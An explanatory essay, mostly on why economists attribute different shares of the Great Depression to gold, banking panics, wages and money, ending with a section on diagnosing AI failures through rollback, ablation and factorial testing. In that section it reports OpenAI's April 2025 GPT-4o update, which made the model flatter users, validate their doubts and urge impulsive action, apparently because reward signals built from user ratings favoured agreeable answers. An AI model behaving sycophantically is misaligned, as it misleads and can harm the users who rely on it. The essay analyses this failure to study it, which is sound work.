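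His other reply was that any bias should go the opposite way and understate the benefit of leaving gold. The weakest economies would presumably be the first to leave, and weak economies should recover slowly, yet the countries that left early recovered faster.

This second reply is incomplete, because economies that have fallen furthest may also rebound fastest. *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression* (Bernanke and James, 1991) has figures that help to address this. Industrial production in the 14 countries that left gold in 1931 fell by an average of about 5 percent in 1930 and 12 percent in 1931. In the three countries that stayed on gold until 1936, it fell by about 4 and 11 percent in the same years. The two groups had fallen almost equally far, so a rebound from a deeper fall cannot easily explain why they then diverged.

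Another problem is that one country's departure from gold could harm others. Devaluation makes a country's exports cheaper, and in Bernanke's data the exports of countries on gold shrank 7 to 8 points a year faster than those of countries off it. Part of the 36 percent gap may therefore be output that countries leaving gold took from those that stayed, which the world would not have gained if every country had left. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs argued in 1985 that leaving could also help other countries by relaxing the limits on the world's money supply. The regression measures only the gap between the two groups, so it cannot show which effect was larger.

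### Expected inflation

Prices in the countries that left gold had almost stopped falling by 1932, although their money supplies did not grow until 1933. Bernanke suggested that people had begun to expect inflation, so they held less money and spent more. Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke (2024) investigated this in *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions*, using more than 230,000 monthly and quarterly observations from 27 countries.

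There were no surveys of expected inflation in the 1930s, so Ellison and colleagues estimated it with a forecasting model of the kind that central banks use today, giving it only the figures that people could have seen at the time. They subtracted the predicted inflation from the market interest rate to get the real interest rate, which is the cost of borrowing after allowing for expected price changes. Outside the United States, real interest rates fell by an average of 8.4 percentage points in the year after a country left the gold standard. Higher expected inflation accounted for 7.8 of those points.

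To test whether leaving gold had caused the fall, they compared seven countries that left between September and December 1931 with ten that left after March 1933. In the countries that left early, real interest rates averaged 16.8 percent in the six months before September 1931 and 10.2 percent in the six months after December, a fall of 6.6 points. In the others, the average rose by 1.3 points over the same periods, from 13.1 to 14.4 percent. The difference between the two changes was 7.9 points.

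They also built an artificial comparison country for each of several countries that left gold early, to estimate what would have happened if it had stayed. Denmark's was a mixture of 85 percent the Netherlands, 12 percent the Dutch East Indies and 3 percent Italy, whose real interest rate had closely followed Denmark's before September 1931. Afterwards the mixture's rate stayed high while Denmark's fell.

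The evidence on output is weaker, because suitable monthly figures exist for only seven of the twelve countries whose departures from gold were studied in detail. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Recovering from economic depressions* (2024), output kept falling in several countries after they left gold. Canada's industrial production fell throughout the following year. The American rebound was far stronger than any other, so it is a poor guide to the usual effect of leaving gold.

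These results also bear on the dispute about money and credit. Bernanke thought most of the fall in prices surprised people, because market interest rates stayed well above zero and were about the same in countries on and off gold. Real interest rates of 13 to 17 percent imply instead that people expected prices to fall steeply, which would weaken the case for the credit explanation. But these expectations are estimates from a model. Ellison and colleagues checked them against the prices of commodity futures (contracts to buy goods at a later date), and economists disagree about whether futures prices show that people expected inflation or deflation.

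### Banking panics

Comparing two countries at a time gives conflicting evidence about banking panics. Canada was Friedman and Schwartz's example of a slump without bank failures. In Bernanke and James's data, its industrial production fell about 42 percent between 1929 and 1932, nearly as much as in the United States, where it fell 46 percent.

Bernanke and James preferred to compare Belgium with the Netherlands. Both depended heavily on trade and stayed on the gold standard, but only Belgium had serious banking trouble. Over the same three years, production fell by about 31 percent in Belgium and about 16 percent in the Netherlands. However, most of that gap opened in 1930, before the Belgian panic began in May 1931. Any two countries differ in more than one way, which is a reason to compare many countries.

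In Bernanke and James's sample, 11 countries had serious panics and 13 did not. In 1930, before most of the panics, production fell by 8 percent in the countries with panics and by 6 percent in the others. In 1932, it fell by 16 percent in the countries with panics and by 2 percent in the others. Bernanke and James argued that whether a country had a panic depended more on the structure of its banks than on the depth of its slump. The United States had thousands of small banks that could not spread their risks. In Austria, the Creditanstalt bank owned 64 companies, which made up 65 percent of the country's nominal capital, so it suffered directly when their value fell.

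PANIC is a rough measure. Bernanke and James dated each crisis from historical accounts, and where it had no clear end, they assumed its effects lasted for a year after its worst point. The variable also treats mild and severe crises alike. When they weighted each crisis by how much money depositors had withdrawn, the estimated effect weakened because of Romania, where deposits collapsed in 1931 but industrial production grew by 5 percent that year and fell by 14 percent the next. But leaving out the United States, or Germany and Austria, or all of eastern Europe did not substantially weaken the main results.

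There are three estimates of what a full year of panic did to output:

| Estimate | What it holds constant | Effect on log output |
|---|---|---|
| Bernanke, 1931–35 | Year and gold membership | −0.093 |
| Bernanke and Carey, 1931–36 | Year, country, wages, prices, strikes and the previous year's output | −0.144 |
| Bernanke and James, 1930–36 | Country, wages, prices, exports and the central bank's interest rate | −0.166 |

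The figure of −0.093 means a year of panic lowered output by about 9 percent, compared with a country of the same gold status in the same year. This includes any effect panics had through wages and prices. Bernanke and Kevin Carey's figure, which Bernanke reported in the lecture, corresponds to a fall of about 13 percent. It comes from an equation for how much firms would produce at given wages and prices.

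Wages explain some of the difference between the two figures. Panics lowered money wages by about 2.6 percent, which encouraged firms to produce more. Bernanke and Carey's equation puts this benefit at about 0.6 × 0.026, or 0.016. Bernanke's figure includes the benefit, while Bernanke and Carey's leaves it out. The remaining difference comes from the other factors their equation holds constant and from its slightly different sample. Someone who wants to know how much worse a country did because of its panic needs something like Bernanke's figure, while someone studying how panics disrupted production needs Bernanke and Carey's.

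### Bank failures within the United States

The evidence from inside the United States is less settled. Green and Whiteman had criticised Bernanke's 1983 analysis of bank and business failures. Miron and Rigol (2013) repeated that analysis in *Bank Failures and Output During the Great Depression*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, and got similar results. They then changed some of Bernanke's assumptions.

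March 1933, when Roosevelt closed every bank, had a large influence on Bernanke's estimate of the effect of bank failures. The deposits of suspended banks were seven times as large that month as in the next-worst month. Bernanke's result held when he counted only 15 percent of that month's figure. When Miron and Rigol dropped the month altogether, the effect kept its direction but was no longer statistically significant.

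The assumption about timing mattered even more. Bernanke attributed any link between bank failures and output in the same month to the failures, although a fall in output can also cause banks to fail within a month. When Miron and Rigol instead assumed that a bank failure takes at least a month to affect production, failures no longer predicted lower output. The data cannot show which assumption is right, and Miron and Rigol did not claim to have proved Bernanke wrong.

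Miron and Rigol also asked how much the failures could explain if Bernanke's assumption were correct. Adding bank and business failures to an equation based on money did not help it explain the fall in output from 1929 to 1933. Industrial production had already dropped by 28.8 percent, almost half of its total fall, by the first wave of bank failures in November 1930. They concluded that bank failures had mattered mainly because they reduced the money supply.

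A better test compares banks that faced the same slump under different policies. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) does this for Mississippi. In 1913 the organisers of the Federal Reserve put the southern half of the state under its Atlanta bank and the northern half under its St. Louis bank. Both halves had the same state laws, and the counties along the dividing line were similar.

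The Atlanta reserve bank believed in lending freely in a panic to sound banks that were short of cash. The St. Louis reserve bank believed that credit should shrink in a recession, when business needed less of it. St. Louis demanded two dollars of a bank's best assets as security for each dollar it lent. Both policies were older than the Depression and had little to do with Mississippi, which was a small part of each district.

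A panic hit the state in late 1930. Between July 1930 and July 1931, the number of banks fell by 10 percent in the Atlanta half and by 19 percent in the St. Louis half. In July 1931 the St. Louis Fed dropped its opposition to emergency lending and eased its terms. Over the next two years each half lost about 15 percent of its banks.

These counts fit the argument, but the Atlanta half had lost 10 percent of its banks in the year before the panic and the St. Louis half only 1 percent, so losses over the whole four years were almost equal. Richardson and Troost followed each bank instead of relying on totals, and distinguished between temporary closures, permanent failures and mergers. They found that banks in the Atlanta half were more likely to survive, and that lending held up better and business recovered sooner there. Failures during the 1930 panic were followed by larger falls in wholesale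 trade, but failures at other times, or because of bad loans, showed little or no such link.

Compared with the national monthly figures, this is better evidence that emergency lending could save banks and that saving them helped business. It does not show whether the benefit came through money or credit, because a surviving bank keeps both its deposits and its loans.

### Wages

The comparison also supports the view that rigid wages made the Depression worse. In Bernanke's regressions, real wages (wages relative to prices) grew about 6 percentage points a year faster in countries on the gold standard. In Bernanke and Carey's equation for 22 countries, a 10 percent increase in wages reduced output by about 6 percent within the year, and a 10 percent increase in prices raised it by about 7 percent. The two effects are nearly equal and opposite, as we would expect if employers respond to real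 wages.

But the same explanation poorly fits changes over time. In those 22 countries, average output in 1936 was almost 10 percent above its 1929 level, although real wages were still nearly 20 percent higher than in 1929. In the United States, output recovered strongly while real wages rose. Bernanke and Carey calculated that productive capacity would have had to grow by 5.6 percent a year to reconcile these facts. Alternatively, employers may have been paying less than the official wage rates. If the gap between actual and official wages was similar everywhere, it would distort comparisons over time but not between countries.

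Both results can be true because the yearly dummies remove the average change across all the countries from one year to the next. Bernanke and Carey's equation can therefore show that a country with higher wages produced less than others in the same year, but not why the whole group recovered.

### Gold, panics and credit

Even comparing 26 countries doesn't fully separate some of the causes. When Bernanke added PANIC to the regression, the difference in manufacturing growth between countries on and off gold shrank from 7.0 to 5.0 points a year, because countries on gold had more panics. The coefficients imply that they spent about 2.7 more months of each year in a panic than countries off gold.

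The missing 2 points could be attributed to gold or to panics, depending on why gold countries had more panics. Bernanke and James found almost no serious panics in countries that had already left gold. This suggests that leaving helped to prevent them, although most of those countries had also reformed their banks by then. If leaving did prevent panics, a finance minister deciding in 1932 whether to leave gold should have counted all 7 points, while an economist measuring gold's effect apart from the panics it caused should use 5.

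The effects of money and credit are harder to separate, because panics reduced both. A year of panic lowered a country's money supply by about 8 percent but had no clear effect on its wholesale prices. Bernanke took this as a sign that panics had reduced output mostly by disrupting credit. He reasoned that a small country on the gold standard takes its prices from the rest of the world. But the same theory predicts that gold will flow in to replace the lost money, and the money supply fell anyway. He suggested that depositors may have feared a devaluation and sent their money abroad. That would explain the fall, but it would also mean that panics did more than disrupt credit.

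The United States was too large to take its prices from the rest of the world. Bernanke and James found that American bank failures helped to explain the monthly fall in American prices between 1928 and 1932, and the gold standard may have passed that fall on to other countries. The yearly dummies absorb any harm that American panics did equally to every country, so the regressions cannot measure it. The regressions are even less informative about how the Depression began, because almost every country was on gold in 1929 and 1930, leaving too few countries off gold for comparison.

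## Why studies give the same cause different shares of the Depression

Comparing countries shows how much worse a country did if it stayed on gold or had a banking panic, but not how much of the American collapse each cause accounts for. Economists have tried to estimate those shares with models of the whole economy, and their answers differ widely. Bordo, Erceg and Evans (1997), in *Money, Sticky Wages, and the Great Depression*, studied how a shrinking money supply reduced output because wages were slow to fall. They later estimated that this accounted for about 70 percent of the fall in output from 1929 to 1933. Cole and Ohanian (2001), in *Re-Examining the Contributions of Money and Banking Shocks*, found that high wages accounted for about 3 percentage points of a 38 percent fall, or 8 percent of it.

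### Artificial economies

To get a share from a model, an economist writes equations for how households work and spend, how firms hire and invest, and how wages and prices adjust. The economist chooses numbers for the equations so that the model behaves like the real economy in normal times, then changes one thing, such as the wage, by as much as it changed in the 1930s, and solves the equations year by year with the other causes left out. The share is the simulated fall in output divided by the actual fall. This method is like adding one fault to a sound system, so the share leaves out interactions between that cause and the others.

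Cole and Ohanian divided their model economy into two sectors. Manufacturing and government, with 28 percent of employment, had to pay the manufacturing wage of the 1930s, while wages elsewhere could fall. The manufacturing wage peaked in 1931 at about 7 percent above its trend. Output in the model was 2.8 percent below trend in 1932, or 4.8 percent below when they made half the economy pay the high wage.

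Bordo and colleagues built a model with a single sector in which all wages adjust slowly, and fed in the fall in the money supply. In the model, prices drop unexpectedly, wages lag behind, and firms cut hours and investment. The simulation closely follows actual output, hours and wages, especially up to 1932. Bordo and colleagues noted that this fit shows only that the data do not reject their explanation, and that others might fit equally well.

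In *What – or Who – Started the Great Depression?*, Ohanian (2009) attributed much of the early slump to President Herbert Hoover. In November 1929 Hoover asked the heads of large industrial firms not to cut wages and to spread the available work by shortening hours. In return, union leaders agreed not to strike or demand raises. Prices then fell while money wages barely moved, so by late 1931 real wages in manufacturing had risen by more than 10 percent. In Ohanian's model, where industrial firms pay that wage and keep to the shorter workweek, output falls by about 20 percent. By contrast, in farming, which the programme did not cover, real wages fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1931 and hours worked rose slightly.

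V. V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan developed a different method, called business cycle accounting. They start with a model in which markets work smoothly and measure the gaps, which they call wedges, between the real economy and each of the model's equations. The labour wedge, for example, is the gap between the wage and the value that households put on an hour of their time. Ohanian calculated that the manufacturing wage was about 30 percent above that value in 1931. The productivity wedge is output lost because the same labour and capital produce less. The model reproduces the data exactly when it includes all the wedges, so running it with only some of them shows which ones matter. Cole, Ohanian and Leung (2005) report in *Deflation and the International Great Depression* that explaining the American Depression requires both a productivity wedge and a labour wedge. But this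 doesn't identify the underlying causes, because unions, rigid wages and government policy can all produce the same labour wedge.

### Statistical decompositions

A statistical decomposition relies less on assumptions about how people behave. An economist uses past output, prices, lending and interest rates to predict each month's figures, and attributes the prediction errors to shocks. Several shocks can contribute to one error, so the economist needs rules for telling them apart. If banks become less willing to lend, for example, lending should fall and interest rates on loans should rise, whereas if firms want fewer loans, both should fall. Rules of this kind are called sign restrictions. The economist then estimates how each shock affects output over the following months and adds up the effects:

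yₜ = bₜ + Σⱼ Σₛ θⱼₛ εⱼ,ₜ₋ₛ

Here yₜ is output growth in month t, and bₜ is what growth would have been without any shocks. εⱼ,ₜ₋ₛ is the size of shock j in month t − s, and θⱼₛ is the effect of a shock j of size 1 after s months. The inner sum is the total contribution of shock j. The contributions add up to the whole difference between yₜ and bₜ only because the equation has no term for interactions.

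Using this method, Breitenlechner, Mathy and Scharler (2023) found in *Decomposing the U.S. Great Depression* that cuts in loan supply lowered output growth between 1931 and 1933, during the banking crises. *Depression Econometrics* applies a related method to monetary policy and finds only moderate effects. In an older test, summarised in Wheeler's *The Economics of the Great Depression* (1998), James Fackler found no dominant explanation. Changes in spending best matched the phases of the slump, while credit was a good explanation for the periods around the stock market crash and the bank panics.

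Recent studies often explain something narrower than the fall in output. Mitchener and Richardson, in *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression*, studied why bank lending fell. Surviving banks cut their loans when depositors withdrew money in panics, and these cuts explain about a third of the fall in lending between 1929 and 1932. Bank failures explain less than half as much.

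| Study | Method | Period | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordo and colleagues | Artificial economy with money shocks and slow wages | 1929–33 | US output | About 70% of the fall |
| Cole and Ohanian, wages | Artificial economy with the observed manufacturing wage | 1929–33 | US output per adult, against trend | About 3 points of 38 |
| Cole and Ohanian, banks | Artificial economy with lost bank capacity | 1929–33 | US output per adult, against trend | Less than 1 point of 38 |
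| Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan | Business cycle accounting | The Depression | US economic activity | Productivity and labour wedges both needed |
| Ohanian | Artificial economy with the observed industrial wage and workweek | Late 1929 to late 1931 | US output and hours | A fall of about 20% |
| Breitenlechner and colleagues | Statistical decomposition | 1931–33 | US output growth | Loan supply lowered growth |
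| Mitchener and Richardson | Estimate of how panics affected surviving banks | 1929–32 | US bank lending | About a third of the fall |

### Baselines and years

Some of these results would differ even if economists agreed about the causes, because studies measure the fall in output differently. Total US output fell nearly 30 percent, but Cole and Ohanian measured output per adult against a trend that rises 1.9 percent a year and found a fall of almost 40 percent. A cause that took 10 percentage points off output would account for about a third of the smaller fall and a quarter of the larger one.

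A cause's share also depends on the year from which a study measures the decline. On Cole and Ohanian's figures, output was 13 percent below trend in 1930 and 39 percent below in 1933. If bank panics, which became serious only in late 1930, caused 12 points of the decline, their share would be 31 percent (12/39) measured from 1929 but 46 percent (12/26) measured from 1930.

Ohanian and Ozturk (2024), in *The Great Depression May Have Started Sooner Than We Thought!*, stress that the drop in 1930 came before deflation, bank distress or the fall in the money supply had become large. The drop is therefore hard to explain by those three causes. The timing does not rule out monetary policy, because the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since 1928.

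### How a shock spreads

Baselines cannot explain the gap between 8 and 70 percent. Much of it comes from what the models assume about wages and prices. In a comment published with Cole and Ohanian's paper, Bordo and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to this equation for manufacturing, which Cole and Ohanian had used:

h = k − 3(w − p − a)

Here h is hours worked, k is capital, a is productivity, w is the wage and p is the price of manufactured goods, all in logarithms. Both w and p are measured relative to prices in general. Employers care about w − p because it compares the cost of labour with the price of what they sell. A 1 percent rise in the wage relative to the price of manufactured goods lowers hours by about 3 percent, so a modest disagreement about w − p leads to a large one about the share of the Depression attributed to wages.

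In Cole and Ohanian's model, high wages make manufactured goods scarce, which raises their price. The higher price reduces the effective wage increase in 1931 from 6.8 percent to 2.4 percent, and hours fall by only about 7 percent. Bordo and colleagues replied that the relative price of manufactured goods had fallen by almost 10 percent. By their figures, wages rose 18.9 percent relative to the price of manufactured goods, enough to cut hours by roughly 40 percent if nothing else changed.

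That is a strong objection to the 8 percent figure, but it does not establish the 70 percent one. As Cole and Ohanian pointed out, manufactured goods may have become cheap because people stopped buying them. A simulation that uses the observed w − p would then attribute to wages damage that began with a fall in demand.

Bordo and colleagues also objected to the assumption that all wages outside manufacturing and government could fall freely. Cole and Ohanian had based this assumption on farm wages, but farming produced only about 10 percent of national income. Employment outside farming and manufacturing fell by 30 percent, which would be unlikely if wages there had adjusted easily.

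The assumptions matter even more for banks. Cole and Ohanian measured the damage by the share of deposits held in banks that failed or suspended payments, which was about 19 percent between 1930 and 1933. Banking contributed only about 1 percent of the value of national output, so in their model, losing 19 percent of it lowers output by about 0.19 × 1 percent, or 0.2 percent.

Mark Gertler, the other commentator, pointed out that this calculation assumes firms keep using all their other inputs. A firm that cannot borrow to buy materials may also send its workers home, and then its output can fall in proportion to its loans. Gertler roughly estimated that banks had lost half their capital, so on these assumptions output at firms that depended on banks could fall by as much as 50 percent. He used this simple model to show that one assumption about workers can turn a negligible effect into an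 enormous one, and did not mean it as a serious estimate.

Mitchener and Richardson's results support another of Gertler's criticisms, that deposits in failed banks are a poor measure of lost lending. During panics, surviving banks cut their loans by more than twice the amount lost through failures, and Cole and Ohanian's measure leaves those cuts out.

Cole and Ohanian had evidence that did not depend on their model. States with more bank closures did not have clearly deeper slumps. Between 1966 and 1976, three strikes closed Irish banks that held over 80 percent of the country's money, one of them for six months, and the economic damage was small. But Irish customers presumably expected solvent banks to reopen, and American depositors in 1931 could not expect that. Bernanke, who took part in the discussion of the paper, answered the comparison of states by pointing out that if people in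 Alabama lose their credit and stop buying cars, output falls in Michigan.

### Counting a cause and its channel

Two studies can agree about every effect and still report shares that add up to more than 100%. Suppose a fall in the money supply lowers output by 20 points, 12 by setting off bank panics and 8 in other ways, such as making borrowing more expensive.

If the money supply had not fallen, output would have been 20 points higher. If the government had stopped the panics but let the money supply fall, output would have been 12 points higher. Money therefore "explains" 20 points and panics "explain" 12, which together make 160 percent of the actual 20-point fall.

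The 8 points and the 12 points in this example add up without interacting, but the 12 are counted twice, once for the cause and again for its channel. Listing the routes instead gives a total of 100 percent, with 12 points through panics and 8 by other routes, but this doesn't mean that money caused only 8 points.

The two methods can also give panics different shares. An economist who feeds the observed panics into an artificial economy attributes all 12 points to the panics, whatever caused them. A statistical decomposition that works as intended attributes to panics only what the other shocks do not explain, so their share would be zero if money caused every panic. Suppose some panics had another origin, such as fraud, and added 3 points to the fall. The total fall is then 23 points, of which panics account for 15 by the first method and 3 by the second. The same issue arose in the comparison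 of countries, where adding panics to the regression reduced the estimated effect of gold.

This helps explain the conflict over money. Bordo and colleagues' monetary shock includes money that disappeared because banks failed, so their 70 percent includes some of the damage from panics. *Depression Econometrics* estimates the effects of a narrower cause, surprises in monetary policy. If a central bank usually stood by while banks failed, doing so again might produce no surprise. The different definitions explain only part of the conflict, because *Depression Econometrics* still finds moderate effects when it compares forecasts made with and without the policy instrument at critical moments.

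Hoover's wage policy also overlaps with money. Freezing wages would have done much less harm without falling prices, which themselves would have done less harm if wages had fallen too. Ohanian uses the policy to explain why deflation was so damaging in the 1930s. Adding his 20 percent fall to Bordo and colleagues' monetary effect would therefore count some of the same lost output twice.

### Bernanke's argument with Cole and Ohanian

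Cole and Ohanian doubted that deflation could explain the Depression at all. Prices fell about 20 percent between 1920 and 1922 and again between 1929 and 1932, but output fell only 4 percent below trend the first time and 36 percent the second. Bernanke replied that the earlier deflation had followed a burst of inflation that people expected to be temporary, and that wages were more flexible then. He also criticised Cole and Ohanian for ignoring evidence from other countries. Annual figures also understated the earlier slump. Bordo and colleagues cited quarterly figures in which output fell 17 percent in a year.

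Cole and Ohanian suggested looking instead at productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. American productivity fell about 14 percent below trend between 1929 and 1933. Some of this may be measurement error, because idle factories still count as capital. Cole and Ohanian tried assuming that the capital in use was 20 percent lower than measured, and that labour was 5 percent higher because firms had kept their best workers. Capital has a weight of about one third and labour two thirds, so the corrections are roughly +7 and −3 points, and productivity still falls by about 11 percent.

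In the *Ben Bernanke* interview, Bernanke objected that a fall in productivity should lower output and raise prices. If the economy produces fewer goods and the amount of money stays the same, each good should cost more. But in the Depression, output and prices both fell, in many countries at once. He also cited research by Alexander Field, which found that technology progressed rapidly in the 1930s. He allowed that productivity might explain some differences between countries in the timing and depth of their slumps.

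The best reply is a working paper by Cole and colleagues, dated a month before the interview. They accepted that lower productivity alone would raise prices, and proposed that a fall in money had lowered prices while a fall in productivity lowered output. They built a model with both a money shock and a productivity shock, and solved for the shock sizes that exactly reproduced output and prices in 17 countries from 1929 to 1933. Productivity accounted for about two thirds of the change in output, and money for almost all of the change in prices.

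Cole and colleagues have good evidence for a second shock. Deflation was similar across the 17 countries, but output fell by different amounts, and the correlation between the two from 1929 to 1932 was almost exactly zero. Real wages and output were positively correlated in each year up to 1933, whereas the correlation should have been negative if high wages were reducing output. It became strongly negative only from 1936. Studies that found high wages harmful had used data from 1935 or 1931–36, and Cole and colleagues concluded that the choice of years explained most of the disagreement.

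The two-thirds figure needs some care, because it is not a simulated fall divided by an actual one. Cole and colleagues calculated

R² = 1 − Σ(simulated − actual)² / Σ(actual)²

where the sums run over every country and year. Suppose productivity alone produced exactly half of the fall everywhere. The simple share would be 50 percent, but R² would be 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent. If money produced the other half, it would also score 75 percent. A score of two thirds requires a simulated fall of only about 42 percent of the actual one, if the proportion is the same everywhere. Cole and colleagues warned that their shares need not sum to one and can even be negative.

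The reply answers Bernanke's objection about prices, but it does not explain why productivity fell. Cole and colleagues tested stock prices, deflation, interest rates, exchange rates, the money supply and banking panics, and found that only stock prices explained much of the fall. They concluded that a financial explanation was the most promising. Susanto Basu had suggested one in the discussion of the earlier paper, that a firm unable to get a loan may have to use a less efficient method of production, which would appear in the statistics as lower productivity.

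If that is right, financial trouble reduced output at least partly by lowering productivity, and Bernanke's explanation and Cole and Ohanian's may account for much of the same lost output. But panics did poorly as an explanation, which is evidence against a simple version in which bank runs caused the whole fall in productivity. Stock prices are also ambiguous evidence, because they fall when investors expect firms to produce and earn less.

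### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Better records of what individual workers earned could settle how much wages rose. Firms tended to lay off their lowest-paid workers first, which raises the average wage even if nobody gets a raise. General Electric and Westinghouse cut the pay of the workers they kept by 10 percent between 1929 and 1931, while the wage survey for their industry showed no change. Cole and Ohanian estimated from modern data that this effect might overstate wages by 15 to 18 percent. If so, manufacturing wages were below trend in 1933, which would weaken the case for both Bordo and colleagues' explanation and Ohanian's later one.

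Evidence can also show how firms respond when they lose a loan, and whether a fall in productivity had financial causes. Fitting a model to overall output and prices is a weak way to find out. Nakamura and Steinsson explain in *Identification in Macroeconomics* (2018) that this tests all of a model's assumptions at once, so a model may fit well only because two errors cancel out. They recommend also checking models against the measured effect of a single change, which can test one part of a model without settling the rest. The different lending policies in the two halves of Mississippi provide that kind of test for banks.

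In the example above, the choice between the 20 points for money and the 12 for panics depends on the decision the figure will inform, and requires no further evidence. A central banker deciding whether to let the money supply shrink needs the 20, while an official who can rescue banks but cannot change monetary policy needs the 12. The decision also determines whether to measure the slump from 1929, from 1930 or against a rising trend, and whether to explain output or lending.

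## Re-running an AI system to find which change caused a failure

Economists can simulate the 1930s, but they cannot rerun the decade with a different Federal Reserve. When an AI system starts to fail, its developer can often run something close to that experiment by restoring the old version, adding the changes back one at a time and measuring the failure after each. This is slower and more expensive than it sounds, and companies that publish accounts of their failures seldom report testing the changes in combination.

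### Rolling back and adding changes again

Suppose a company releases changes A and B together, and users complain about harmful answers. The engineers first reproduce the failure by running the new version on prompts like those in the complaints until they can measure how often it fails. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may produce a bad answer one time and a good one the next. If one answer in 200 is bad, an engineer needs about 600 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

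The engineers then roll back to the version from before the update and run it on the same prompts. If A and B are the flaw and the missing check from the two-fault example, this comparison gives the 11-point rise for the whole update but not the separate effects of A and B.

The engineers can separate the effects of A and B by adding each one alone to the old version, or by removing one component at a time from the failing version (ablation). The two methods give different answers when the changes interact. Adding A to the old version raises the harm rate by 1 point, while removing it from the new version lowers the rate by 9 points.

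A factorial test covers both cases by running every combination of the changes: neither, A alone, B alone and both. It measures the effect of each change with and without the other, and the size of their interaction, but dividing the interaction between A and B still requires a rule such as the Shapley value. The test also detects redundant causes, which ablation can miss because removing only one of them changes nothing.

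### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

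OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company builds such updates. The model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates it before release.

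The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that in combination they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal had probably added to the sycophancy.

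Harmless changes could do this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 2 points below an honest one, and each of three new signals scores it 0.8 points above. With one new signal, the honest answer still leads by 1.2 points, and with two it leads by 0.4. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.4, so training now pushes the model toward flattery. An engineer who tested the new signals one at a time would see no flattery. Removing any one of them from the finished mixture would fix the problem, so the engineer might wrongly conclude that the removed signal was the only cause.

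The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, but it doesn't show which of the changes in the update were responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions with only some of the changes and compare how sycophantic they were, and it reported no such comparison. It was also unsure about the role of memory, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

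OpenAI's usual tests could not have shown which change caused the problem. Three changes make eight possible versions of the model, including the old one. Testing the old model, each change alone, and all three together covers five versions and leaves out the three that combine two changes. But even running the usual tests on all eight would have missed the problem, because OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Results from its other evaluations looked good, as did those from an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model.

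Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but the company launched it anyway. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was that OpenAI had followed its automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' judgment.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. In March 2026 some users began to complain that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post-mortem dated 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes.

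| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The default reasoning effort determines how long the model thinks unless the user chooses otherwise. Anthropic lowered it from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The bug came from an attempt to make idle sessions cheaper and quicker to resume. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but it did so on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100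 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail.

The instruction took effect six days after Anthropic fixed the bug and nine days after it restored the high reasoning setting. Only the low setting and the bug overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April. Anyone who knew these dates could have compared periods with one change, two changes and none. Users did not know the dates, and each change affected different people on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like one vague decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not easily distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

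Dates alone would not have identified the cause either, because Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, on the same day as the instruction to write less. A rise in complaints after 16 April could have come from the model or the instruction. Users could also change the reasoning effort themselves. Most kept the medium setting, but those who switched back to high presumably cared more about quality, which would distort a comparison of the two groups.

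Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One was an internal test of how Anthropic's servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers used. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm it.

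Anthropic used ablation to investigate the instruction to write less. Weeks of internal testing before the release had found no loss of quality. Engineers later removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is better evidence than the timing of complaints because it compares each model with and without the instruction, which separates the instruction's effect from that of the arrival of Opus 4.7.

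Anthropic did not publish the number of evaluations or runs behind the figure, and with enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed a drop. Anthropic also wrote that the instruction had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might do more or less damage in a different prompt.

### Older bugs and Grok's instructions

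Anthropic had a similar experience earlier, in August and September 2025, when three overlapping infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows that a change that is harmless in itself can set off a failure.

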